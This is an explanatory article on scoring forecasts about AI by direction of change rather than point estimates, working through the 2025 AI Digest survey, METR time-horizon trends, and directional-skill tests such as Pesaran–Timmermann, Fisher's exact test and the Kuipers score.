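# Scoring AI forecasts on direction of change rather than point estimates

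## Forecasts about AI and the ways to mark them

A forecast about artificial intelligence is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by some date, what they will earn, or how they will affect society. Companies, governments and researchers rely on such forecasts because AI changes quickly and plans for it take time. Once the date arrives, anyone can score the forecast by whether it got the direction of change right, how far the predicted number was from the real one, or how much probability the forecaster gave to the outcome. The same forecast often does well on one of these scores and badly on another, so choosing a score also means deciding what counts as being right.

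### The forms a forecast can take

The form of a forecast limits how it can be scored. The simplest forecasts give only a direction, such as "AI companies' revenue will rise next year." They place the outcome above or below a reference value, usually the latest known figure, without specifying the size of the change.

A point forecast is a single number for a quantity, such as revenue of $16 billion. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) argues that forecasts of an uncertain future ought to be probability distributions, and attributes the continued use of single numbers to decision making, reporting requirements, communication and tradition, among other reasons. A forecaster with a range of possible outcomes in mind can report the mean (the probability-weighted average), the median (the outcome is as likely to be above it as below) or the mode (the most likely value),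 and these can differ widely for a lopsided quantity. Forecasters asked only for their "best prediction" may each report something different. Gneiting recommends telling them beforehand either which summary to report or how they will be scored.

*Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) shows how a point forecast can mislead. An epidemiologist's distribution may put most of its weight on two outcomes, a quiet season and an epidemic. A single number from the middle would lead officials to prepare for a medium-sized outbreak, which the distribution makes unlikely. The same work describes interval forecasts, which give a range of likely values with a stated probability, as a supplement to point forecasts. About 95 of every 100 95% intervals should contain the outcome.

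Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, gave a forecast of this kind on the blog Planned Obsolescence for the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026. Cotra's median was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion, so Cotra gave a 60% chance to the range between them. The outcome will probably be above the median and well inside the range. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put OpenAI alone at over $40 billion in August, and Anthropic reported about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

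For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster gives a probability. A date forecast similarly gives a probability for each date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from spring 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, developed this measure of ability by task length, called the time horizon.

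A full distribution covers every value the quantity could take. Forecasters can supply it as a formula, a list of quantiles or a large set of simulated outcomes, as *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes. From a distribution, a reader can work out the median, any interval, and the chance that the quantity will rise. A reader can't recover the distribution from one of these summaries, because a forecaster who gives a median of $16 billion could be nearly certain of that figure or have almost no idea.

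### How a question resolves

Resolving a forecasting question means settling its answer so that forecasts can be scored. On Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, a yes-or-no question normally resolves to yes or no, and a question about a quantity resolves to a value or to "outside the range". Administrators follow the resolution criteria, the written terms that define what counts as an answer. Metaculus compares these terms to a legal contract. If two careful readers understand them differently, one may get a poor score through no fault of their own.

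Metaculus resolves a question as ambiguous when the facts remain too unclear to settle it, and annuls it when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed, for example because a data source changed its method. Metaculus scores neither kind, so they don't count toward a forecaster's record.

### Why a score needs a baseline

An error of $14 billion is hard to judge without knowing how well a person with no insight would have done. A baseline forecast, which is a mechanical prediction such as "no change" or "the trend continues", provides that comparison. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* cites a finding by Morlidge that, across multiple businesses, half of the forecasts were no better than assuming no change.

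Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two baselines for probability forecasts. One is chance, meaning 50% on a yes-or-no question and a flat distribution on a quantity. The other is the forecasts of everyone else who answered the same question. An obvious baseline for directional forecasts is a person who always predicts "up". On AI benchmarks, where the best score so far can hardly fall, that person will have an excellent hit rate (the share of forecasts on the correct side) without knowing anything about AI.

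Even with a baseline, the score on one question is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening. If it happens, a forecaster who gave it 99% will outscore one who gave it 80%, but if it doesn't, the first forecaster will score much worse. It takes many such questions to show that 80% was the better forecast.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* contains most of these forms, and its outcomes are known. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations about AI, created the survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It invited people to record their expectations for 2025 during a debate about whether AI progress was stalling. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after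 filtering.

The respondents were not representative of the public, or even of AI experts. Most came through AI Digest's posts on X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. This group was probably more inclined than most to predict fast progress.

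Every question was optional, so the number of respondents varied, with 380 people answering the first question and 317 the one on revenue. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the group's forecast for each quantity is the median of the individual medians. Five of the seven quantities were the best scores that AI systems would reach on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The sixth was the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The seventh was the percentage of Americans in a monthly Gallup poll who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

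| Quantity, end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning engineering; 1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems in Python) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer desktop) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
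| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Summed annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Public concern | 0.38% to 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The group's median forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. They were 20 points too low on Cybench, nearly 13 too low on OSWorld, and about 7 too high on SWE-bench Verified. All seven medians and all seven outcomes were above the starting values.

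The starting values are not fully reliable. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so late respondents knew about it and early ones did not, which is why the table has second figures. o3's reported score of 24% on FrontierMath had already passed the early group's median forecast before 2025 began. The organisers gave 35% as the best Cybench score so far, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% with o1, an earlier OpenAI model.

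Some outcomes also need careful interpretation. The FrontierMath starting figure of 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, while the outcome came from Epoch AI's, which tends to give somewhat lower scores. The RE-Bench outcome covers only five of the original seven tasks. A major update in July 2025 altered most of the OSWorld tasks. Epoch AI also revised the OSWorld outcome after publication, from 66.3% to 72.6%. The higher figure matches a result that the developer Simular (2025) announced on 16 December and is just above the benchmark's human score of 72.36%.

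The survey also included four yes-or-no questions about the risk ratings OpenAI gives its own models. Under a 2023 framework, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, before accounting for safeguards. Respondents gave the probability that the rating in each area would go up a level by the end of 2025.

| Risk area | Change in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
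| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None: OpenAI dropped the category |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025 and dropped persuasion from the ratings, which would be grounds for annulling the question under Metaculus's rules. The chemical and biological category remained in a different form. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve that question as ambiguous too, but the final resolution was yes, which shows that people still need to use judgement when they apply written criteria.

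Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated this risk, mainly because they doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. That may well be true of their reasoning, but the 30% forecast itself is harder to fault, because about three in ten of the events to which a good forecaster gives 30% should happen. Scores made for probabilities, such as the Brier score, take account of this, while a simple count of right and wrong calls treats 30% as a "no".

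### One forecast, three verdicts

The verdict on the revenue forecast depends heavily on how it is scored. The forecast was right on direction, because the group expected revenue to rise from $4.7 billion and it did. It was badly wrong on level, because the median forecast was $16 billion and actual revenue was $30.4 billion, nearly twice as much, leaving an error of $14.4 billion. It can't be scored on probability, because a median alone doesn't give the chance of revenue reaching $20 billion or $30 billion. Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer, and 57.7% of the 111 valid ranges for revenue contained it. This result helps assess those respondents' ranges, but it can't supply the probabilities missing from the group's forecast.

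Misreading the question probably explains little of the miss. Cotra, who came third in the survey, forecast $17 billion and had at first taken the question to mean total revenue over the year, which was very close to that. Cotra then realised that the forecast must have come from multiplying the survey's starting figure, which was already annualised, so it was fair to compare the forecast with the much higher outcome.

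The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion combined OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 with later figures for the other two companies. With hindsight, Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The group easily beat a "no change" baseline on either figure, but whether it improved on a simple extrapolation depends on which figure the extrapolation starts from. According to calculations by You and Bye, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024. Tripling $4.7 billion gives about $14 billion, which is slightly less accurate than the group's forecast. Tripling $6.4 billion gives about $19 billion, which is more accurate than the group's forecast.

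Whether a forecast's direction or its point estimate matters more depends on how the forecast is used. A laboratory that had bought computing capacity to serve $16 billion worth of customers would have ended the year badly short of capacity, even though it was right that sales would grow. The same error would not have harmed someone who only had to decide whether the AI business was still expanding.

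## What counts as the direction of change

To score a forecast on direction, a scorer compares the forecast and the outcome with the same reference value, r. The direction of change is the sign of y − r, where y is the outcome, which is positive if the outcome is above r, negative if it is below, and zero if they are equal. The direction of a point forecast f is the sign of f − r. The forecast is a hit if the two signs match, and the hit rate is the share of forecasts that are hits.

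The 2025 survey's revenue forecast of $16 billion was a hit. Forecasts of $5 billion and $500 billion would also have been hits, because the hit rate does not measure how far a forecast is from the outcome.

### Four meanings of "direction"

People use "direction" for four different comparisons, and a forecaster can do well on one and badly on another.

| Meaning | Comparison | The 2025 revenue forecast |
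|---|---|---|
| Change from the last value | Outcome against the last known figure | Up: $30.4 billion against $4.7 billion |
| Change relative to a trend or consensus | Outcome against what a trend or other forecasters imply | Above trend: $30.4 billion against about $14 billion or $19 billion |
| Bias | Outcome against the forecast itself | Forecast too low: $30.4 billion against $16 billion |
| Revision | A forecaster's new forecast against the old one | None, because the survey asked only once |

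The two starting figures for 2024 revenue give two values for the trend, and whether the forecast was a hit depends on which one is used. The group's forecast of $16 billion and the outcome were both above the lower value, so the forecast was a hit. Measured against the higher value, the group wrongly predicted slower growth than the trend.

Bias is more a property of the forecasts than of the world. All seven of the survey's numeric medians correctly predicted the direction of change from the last value, but five were too low and two (SWE-bench Verified and public concern) were too high. In 2026, Cotra similarly found that software engineering forecasts from the month before were already "much too conservative", in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again*.

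The AI Futures Project made the opposite error in AI 2027, its scenario of AI progress from 2025 to 2027. AI improved, as the project had expected, but more slowly. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%.

### Why revisions should be hard to predict

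A rational forecaster's revisions should average out to zero, because today's probability should already reflect what the forecaster expects future evidence to show. Someone who gives an event 40% today but expects to give it 50% next month has good reason to say 50% now. If revisions were predictable, other people could improve on the forecast just by knowing the forecaster's habits.

The sign of a revision can be predictable even when the average revision is zero, so the rule, often stated, that nobody should be able to predict the sign is only roughly right. Suppose a forecaster gives an event 90% and will learn the answer tomorrow. Nine times in ten the probability will rise by 10 points, and one time in ten it will fall by 90, so the average revision is zero (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90) even though a rise is much more likely. Forecasts of when a milestone will arrive can be lopsided in the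 same way, because each uneventful month may push the date slightly later while a breakthrough moves it much earlier. The sign is unpredictable only when surprises in both directions are about equally likely. Better evidence of irrationality is that past revisions predict the average size and direction of later ones.

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025, then earlier in April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

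The dates shifted slightly in August and moved earlier again in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI would probably be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Less than three months before, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

Three revisions in the same direction in one year could be a sign of drift, meaning the group should have revised further the first time. But the November revision had a specific cause. The group estimated from a METR study of Anthropic that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Under the most aggressive version of the group's own model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Forecasters should revise a lot when something they thought so unlikely appears to have happened. A handful of revisions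 is too few to distinguish drift from a run of real surprises.

### Turning points

A turning point is a reversal, such as a fall after a series of rises. Forecasters make a turning-point error when they predict a reversal that doesn't happen or miss one that does. According to *Turning-point errors and directional errors in forecasting*, people sometimes confuse this error with getting the direction wrong.

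Directional errors and turning-point errors are easy to confuse because they coincide when a forecaster looks one step ahead and knows which way the series last moved. Over several steps, the number of each can differ. If a series has been rising and rises for three more years, a forecaster who predicts three years of falls makes three directional errors but only one turning-point error, the false reversal in the first year. If the series instead rises for two more years and then falls, a forecaster who predicts the fall a year too soon makes one directional error, in the second year, but two turning-point errors: a false reversal in the second year and a missed one in the third.

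A forecaster can therefore have a high hit rate without predicting any reversals. If a company's revenue rises in nine years out of ten, a forecaster who always says "up" will be right 90% of the time but will miss the one year when revenue doesn't rise, which is the year investors most want to know about.

### Why "up" is nearly empty for AI

The survey's five benchmark questions asked about record scores. A record score can't go down, because if every new model does worse, the old record stands. A forecast of "up" could be wrong only if nobody beat the record, which was very unlikely in a year when several well-funded companies were competing to beat it.

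Revenue could have fallen in principle, but it had roughly tripled the year before. Public concern was the only one of the seven that could easily have either risen or fallen. Its rise was small enough that sampling error in the poll could explain it.

The group predicted the direction correctly on all seven questions. Someone who answered "up" every time without reading the questions would have done as well, so the result is no evidence of directional skill. It doesn't show that the group lacked skill either, because the group had almost no chance to demonstrate any on these questions.

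Even a record score, which can only rise or stay the same, can appear to fall if the way it is measured changes. On FrontierMath, the updated starting figure and the outcome came from different testers, so the comparison might well have shown a decline if AI had made no progress in 2025.

### Faster or slower than the trend

A harder question is whether progress will be faster or slower than its trend, and a good hit rate on it would mean more. METR's time horizon is a natural measure to try this on. METR estimates how long each of its test tasks takes a skilled human, then fits a curve showing how an AI model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Because the horizons of leading models have grown roughly exponentially, METR summarises the trend as a doubling time, which is shorter when progress is faster.

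In March 2025, METR first estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original measurements, now called Time Horizon 1.0, and gave a faster recent trend. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at 3.6 months. These three figures suggest steady acceleration, but the January release shows how much the estimates depend on the starting date and the set of tasks.

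| Models included | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.0 | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (using 1.0 figures for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The November doubling time of 110 days is much shorter than the long-run trend of 196 days and somewhat shorter than the 131 days since 2023, but longer than the 89 days since 2024. A forecaster who predicted in January that progress would speed up could therefore be right or wrong, depending on which row is used as the reference. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds to the confusion by giving the original doubling time as four months, which is close to METR's later figure for models since 2023 and far from its first headline estimate.

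### How new tasks changed the trend

Part of the difference between the two columns comes from changes to the task set. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed humans on only five of the 31. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already measured.

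METR's revised time-horizon estimates were mostly lower for older models and higher for newer ones. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. This raised the estimated growth between the two models from 16-fold to 59-fold. They came out 21 months apart, so the implied doubling time fell from 5.2 months to 3.6, even though neither model had changed. The estimates for this pair moved more than most, and across all models since 2023 the doubling time fell by about a fifth.

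METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between test runs, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The old tasks had already shown faster progress in recent years, so the update increased an acceleration that was already there. Even so, Kokotajlo and colleagues list the switch to Time Horizon 1.1 among their reasons for bringing their dates forward in April. The November report changed the tasks again, adding some that were much longer and more open-ended.

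Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people matter less for the trend than for the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in these estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the estimates could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that affects only the hardest tasks could still change the trend, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for one.

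### When measures of acceleration disagree

Even with a fixed measure, a change in the rate of progress is hard to detect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of AI capability, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It looked for the date at which the trend changed most, and counted the change as an acceleration if the later slope was at least twice the earlier one. In the real data, that date was April 2024, when progress went from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, narrowly missing the threshold.

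The method also gives many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. If a forecasting question used this method, someone who always predicted acceleration would often be marked right even if progress were steady.

The answer also depends on whose models are counted. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the ECI trend for OpenAI's models became about twice as steep in 2024, while the trend for Anthropic's models did so only in late 2025. OpenAI's models were setting the records in 2024, so the industry's trend steepened too. The answer to "Did AI progress speed up in 2024?" is therefore yes for the industry and no for Anthropic.

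METR studied the later change in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on a combined index before October 2025 and about 29 a year from then on. METR's main estimate was a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. All of these estimates indicate acceleration, although a speed-up of 1.1 times would hardly matter for planning.

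Measures of AI progress diverge most sharply in 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so a lower figure is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's code had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than in 2022–2025. The ECI and METR's own capability index show no matching change, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A forecast that progress would speed up in 2026 was therefore right if scored on pretraining loss but wrong if scored on either index.

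The measures can diverge because they capture different aspects of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had capability scores of 127 and 149 but about the same loss, so there would seem to be almost no progress between them if judged by loss alone.

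AI progress on work inside companies may fall below METR's trend even if progress on METR's own tests stays on it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend imply. The two could differ because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks.

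### Ties, ceilings and scales

Ties are common when a record is checked often. The best score on a benchmark may stay the same for months and then jump, so "up" is a safe forecast over a year but risky over a week. Scorers need to decide beforehand whether a tie counts as a miss, counts as half a hit or is excluded. They can also require a minimum change so that measurement noise doesn't decide the result. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729, so a small difference between two models may be noise.

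A benchmark's ceiling can make steady progress look like a slowdown. A model that scores 92% can gain at most 8 more points, however much it improves. Time horizon measurements had a similar limit for much of 2026. In May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the suite had too few tasks hard enough for the strongest models.

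Whether progress sped up can depend on the choice of scale, though whether a quantity rose or fell does not. Equal steps add the same amount on a linear scale and multiply by the same factor on a logarithmic scale. The logit scale, which suits percentages, uses the logarithm of the odds, so a step from 90% to 95% is larger than one from 50% to 55%. The made-up figures below cover three successive years.

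| Series | Scale | First change | Second change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon: 1, 2, 3.5 hours | Linear | +1 hour | +1.5 hours | Accelerating |
| Time horizon: 1, 2, 3.5 hours | Logarithmic | 1 doubling | 0.81 doublings | Slowing |
| Benchmark score: 50%, 75%, 92% | Linear | +25 points | +17 points | Slowing |
| Benchmark score: 50%, 75%, 92% | Logit | +1.10 | +1.34 | Accelerating |

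There are reasons to prefer a log scale for time horizons and a logit scale for benchmark scores. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its 2019–2025 time-horizon data much better than a straight line. Exponential growth adds more hours each year than the year before, so on a linear scale "accelerating" would be nearly as safe a forecast as "up". For benchmark scores, Ho and colleagues assume an S-shaped relationship with capability, which becomes a straight line on the logit scale.

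Even a sensible scale can mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimates that GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour in early 2025. Leading models crossed the easy range between those dates, just as the trend was steepening, so some of the measured acceleration may come from the scale.

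## The Pesaran–Timmermann test of directional skill

A forecaster who gets the direction right on 70% of questions may have real insight, or may just say "up" a lot when most things are going up. Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, proposed a test to distinguish the two. It compares the forecaster's hit rate with the rate expected if the same mix of answers were unrelated to the outcomes. The test uses only the directions of the forecasts and outcomes, so it needs no assumption about the distribution of the underlying quantity. Pesaran and Timmermann applied it to surveys of manufacturers, covering price changes in Britain and demand in France.

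### How the test works

Suppose forecaster A has answered 40 questions on whether a measure of AI progress would grow faster or slower than its trend. The first step is to sort the answers into a two-by-two table.

| Forecaster A | Outcome faster | Outcome slower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast faster | 17 | 7 | 24 |
| Forecast slower | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 40 |

The observed hit rate, P, is the share of answers in the two cells where forecast and outcome agree. A was right 17 + 11 = 28 times, so P is 28/40, or 0.70.

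The next step is to work out the hit rate expected by chance, P*. Let Py be the share of outcomes that were "faster" (22/40 = 0.55) and Pz the share of forecasts that were "faster" (24/40 = 0.60). If the forecasts had no connection with the outcomes, both would be "faster" on 0.55 × 0.60 = 33% of questions, and both would be "slower" on 0.45 × 0.40 = 18%. The sum of these is the chance hit rate:

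P* = PyPz + (1 − Py)(1 − Pz) = 0.33 + 0.18 = 0.51

A therefore beat chance by 19 percentage points. To judge whether luck could explain the gap, the scorer needs two variances, which measure how much P and P* would vary from one set of 40 questions to another. With n as the number of questions, they are:

V = P*(1 − P*)/n = 0.00625

V* = [(2Py − 1)²Pz(1 − Pz) + (2Pz − 1)²Py(1 − Py)]/n + 4PyPz(1 − Py)(1 − Pz)/n² = 0.00046

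The test statistic, S, is the gap divided by its standard error:

S = (P − P*)/√(V − V*) = 0.19/0.076 = 2.5

P and P* come from the same answers and tend to rise and fall together, so the difference between them varies less than P alone. The formula therefore subtracts V* from V.

If forecasts and outcomes are independent, S approaches a standard normal distribution as the number of questions grows. An unskilled forecaster would get an S above 1.645 about 5% of the time and above 2.5 about 0.6% of the time, so A's record is good evidence of directional skill.

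Programs differ slightly in how they calculate S. The Python library statsmodels leaves out the last term of V*, which is small because it has n² in the denominator, while the script in *Directional Accuracy Score and Pesaran-Timmermann test in Python* keeps it. For A's record, leaving it out lowers S from 2.50 to 2.47. The p-values (the chance of a result at least this extreme without skill) differ more, because statsmodels by default counts extreme results in both directions, while the script counts only unusually good ones. For A, statsmodels would report 1.4% and the script 0.6%.

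Both programs also treat any number above zero as "up". A user has to subtract the reference value from every forecast and outcome first, or a company's revenue will count as "up" even in a year when it halves.

### The same hit rate without skill

Forecaster B, also invented, answered 40 questions too and was also right on 28.

| Forecaster B | Outcome faster | Outcome slower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
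| Forecast faster | 27 | 7 | 34 |
| Forecast slower | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 32 | 8 | 40 |

In B's set, 80% of the outcomes were "faster", and B predicted "faster" 85% of the time. If B's predictions were unrelated to the outcomes, we would expect them to be correct on 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71% of questions. B was correct on 70%, which is slightly worse, and S is about −0.2.

A forecaster who always predicted "faster" would have been right on 32 of B's questions. B did worse because only one of B's six predictions of a slowdown was correct. On A's questions, that forecaster would have been right 22 times, six fewer than A.

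### When every answer is "up"

The test gives no result for the 2025 AI Digest survey. All seven median forecasts and all seven outcomes were above their starting values, so P, Py, Pz and P* all equal 1. The difference between P and P* is zero and both variances are zero, which leaves S as 0/0. Adding more questions wouldn't change this if every forecast and every outcome were still "up".

The same thing happens if every forecast is "up" but the outcomes vary. The hit rate and P* then both equal the share of outcomes that went up, so the record provides no evidence of whether the forecaster can tell a rise from a fall.

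The formula works with a single "down" forecast, but the result can be very misleading. Suppose a forecaster says "up" 39 times and "down" once, and is right every time. S is then about 6.4, and under the normal distribution a value that high has a probability of less than one in a billion. But someone who placed one "down" at random among the 40 questions would have a 1 in 40 chance of picking the right one. The normal approximation is unreliable when one of the table's four cells would be nearly empty by chance.

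### Related tests

The chi-squared test for two-by-two tables, which is much older than the 1992 Pesaran–Timmermann test, compares all four counts with the counts expected if forecasts and outcomes were independent. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables*, show that S is almost exactly √n times the correlation between the two columns of "faster" and "slower" answers. The chi-squared statistic is n times the square of that correlation. For A it is 6.1, the square of 2.47. Squaring removes the sign, so a forecaster who was wrong as consistently as A was right would get the same chi-squared value.

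With more than two categories, such as "faster", "on trend" and "slower", the chi-squared test and the 1992 test can disagree. Suppose a forecaster always says "slower" before a speed-up and "faster" before a slowdown. The chi-squared test will detect a close relationship between forecasts and outcomes, even though few of the forecasts are correct. The 1992 test counts only the correct forecasts, which is usually what a reader wants to know.

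With a few dozen questions, Fisher's exact test is safer than the normal curve because it calculates the chance directly. Given that 22 of A's outcomes and 24 of A's forecasts were "faster", the chance that 17 or more would coincide is 1.6%. The normal curve gave 0.6%, but A still passes at the 5% level.

Henriksson and Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance Part II*, studied the same problem for investors who predict whether shares will outperform riskless securities. They measure accuracy separately for periods when shares outperform and periods when they don't, then add the two rates. If the forecasts are worthless, the sum is 1. For example, an investor who always predicts that shares will outperform, whom they compare to a stopped clock, is right in 100% of the first kind of period and 0% of the second, so the sum is 1 however often shares outperform. A's sum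 is 17/22 + 11/18 = 1.38, and B's is 27/32 + 1/8 = 0.97.

Henriksson and Merton test whether a sum is above 1 using the same probabilities as Fisher's exact test. They recommend counting only unusually good results as evidence of skill. A sum well below 1 would in principle be valuable, because a reader could reverse the forecasts, but Henriksson and Merton doubt that anyone with enough insight to be wrong so reliably would fail to notice.

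They also warn that a hit rate above 50% is neither enough to prove skill nor necessary for it. Suppose forecaster C answers B's 40 questions and correctly predicts all eight slowdowns, but also predicts 21 that don't happen. C is right only 19 times, a hit rate of 47.5%. The rate expected by chance is only 36.5%, because C usually predicts "slower" and most outcomes are "faster". S is about 2.0, but the evidence is borderline because, by Fisher's test, the chance of catching all eight slowdowns by luck is 5.6%. A laboratory that badly needed warning of slowdowns might still prefer C to B.

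### How much skill: the Kuipers score

S measures how strong the evidence of skill is, not how much skill there is. If A kept up the same pattern over 400 questions, S would rise from 2.5 to about 7.8 without any improvement in the forecasts.

The Kuipers score, which comes from weather forecasting, measures the amount of directional skill. In *FEP*, Tarassow and Schreiber (2018) define it as the detection rate minus the false-detection rate. In the example, the detection rate is the share of "faster" outcomes that the forecaster predicted, and the false-detection rate is the share of "slower" outcomes for which the forecaster wrongly said "faster". A perfect score is 1, and constant or random answers score 0 on average. They warn that the terms vary and that some people call the detection rate the "hit rate", so it helps to check which rate a published figure refers to.

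The Kuipers score always equals Henriksson and Merton's sum minus 1. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* draws this link between the meteorologists' score and the market-timing tests used in finance.

| Measure | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 70% |
| Hit rate expected by chance, P* | 51% | 71% |
| Hit rate from always saying "faster" | 55% | 80% |
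| Test statistic, S | 2.5 | −0.2 |
| Detection rate | 77% | 84% |
| False-detection rate | 39% | 88% |
| Kuipers score | 0.38 | −0.03 |

A forecaster can get a high Kuipers score even when there are very few events to predict. In *A simple method for joint evaluation of skill in directional forecasts*, Sitthiyot and Holasut (2023) compare two perfect records of 400 forecasts, one with a single event and 399 non-events, the other with 193 events and 207 non-events. Both get a Kuipers score of 1, but Sitthiyot and Holasut's own index gives the first record 0.55 and the second 1. A simpler solution is to report the four counts alongside the Kuipers score, so readers can see how many events there were.

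### An application to the Federal Reserve

Sinclair, Stekler and Kitzinger (2007), in *Directional Forecasts of GDP and Inflation*, applied these tests to the US Federal Reserve's staff forecasts for 1966 to 1997. They tested predictions of whether the economy would grow or shrink in a quarter and whether inflation would rise or fall. The table below covers 139 growth forecasts, each made in the last month of the quarter it forecast.

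| Federal Reserve staff | Economy grew | Economy did not grow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast growth | 113 | 6 | 119 |
| Forecast no growth | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 118 | 21 | 139 |

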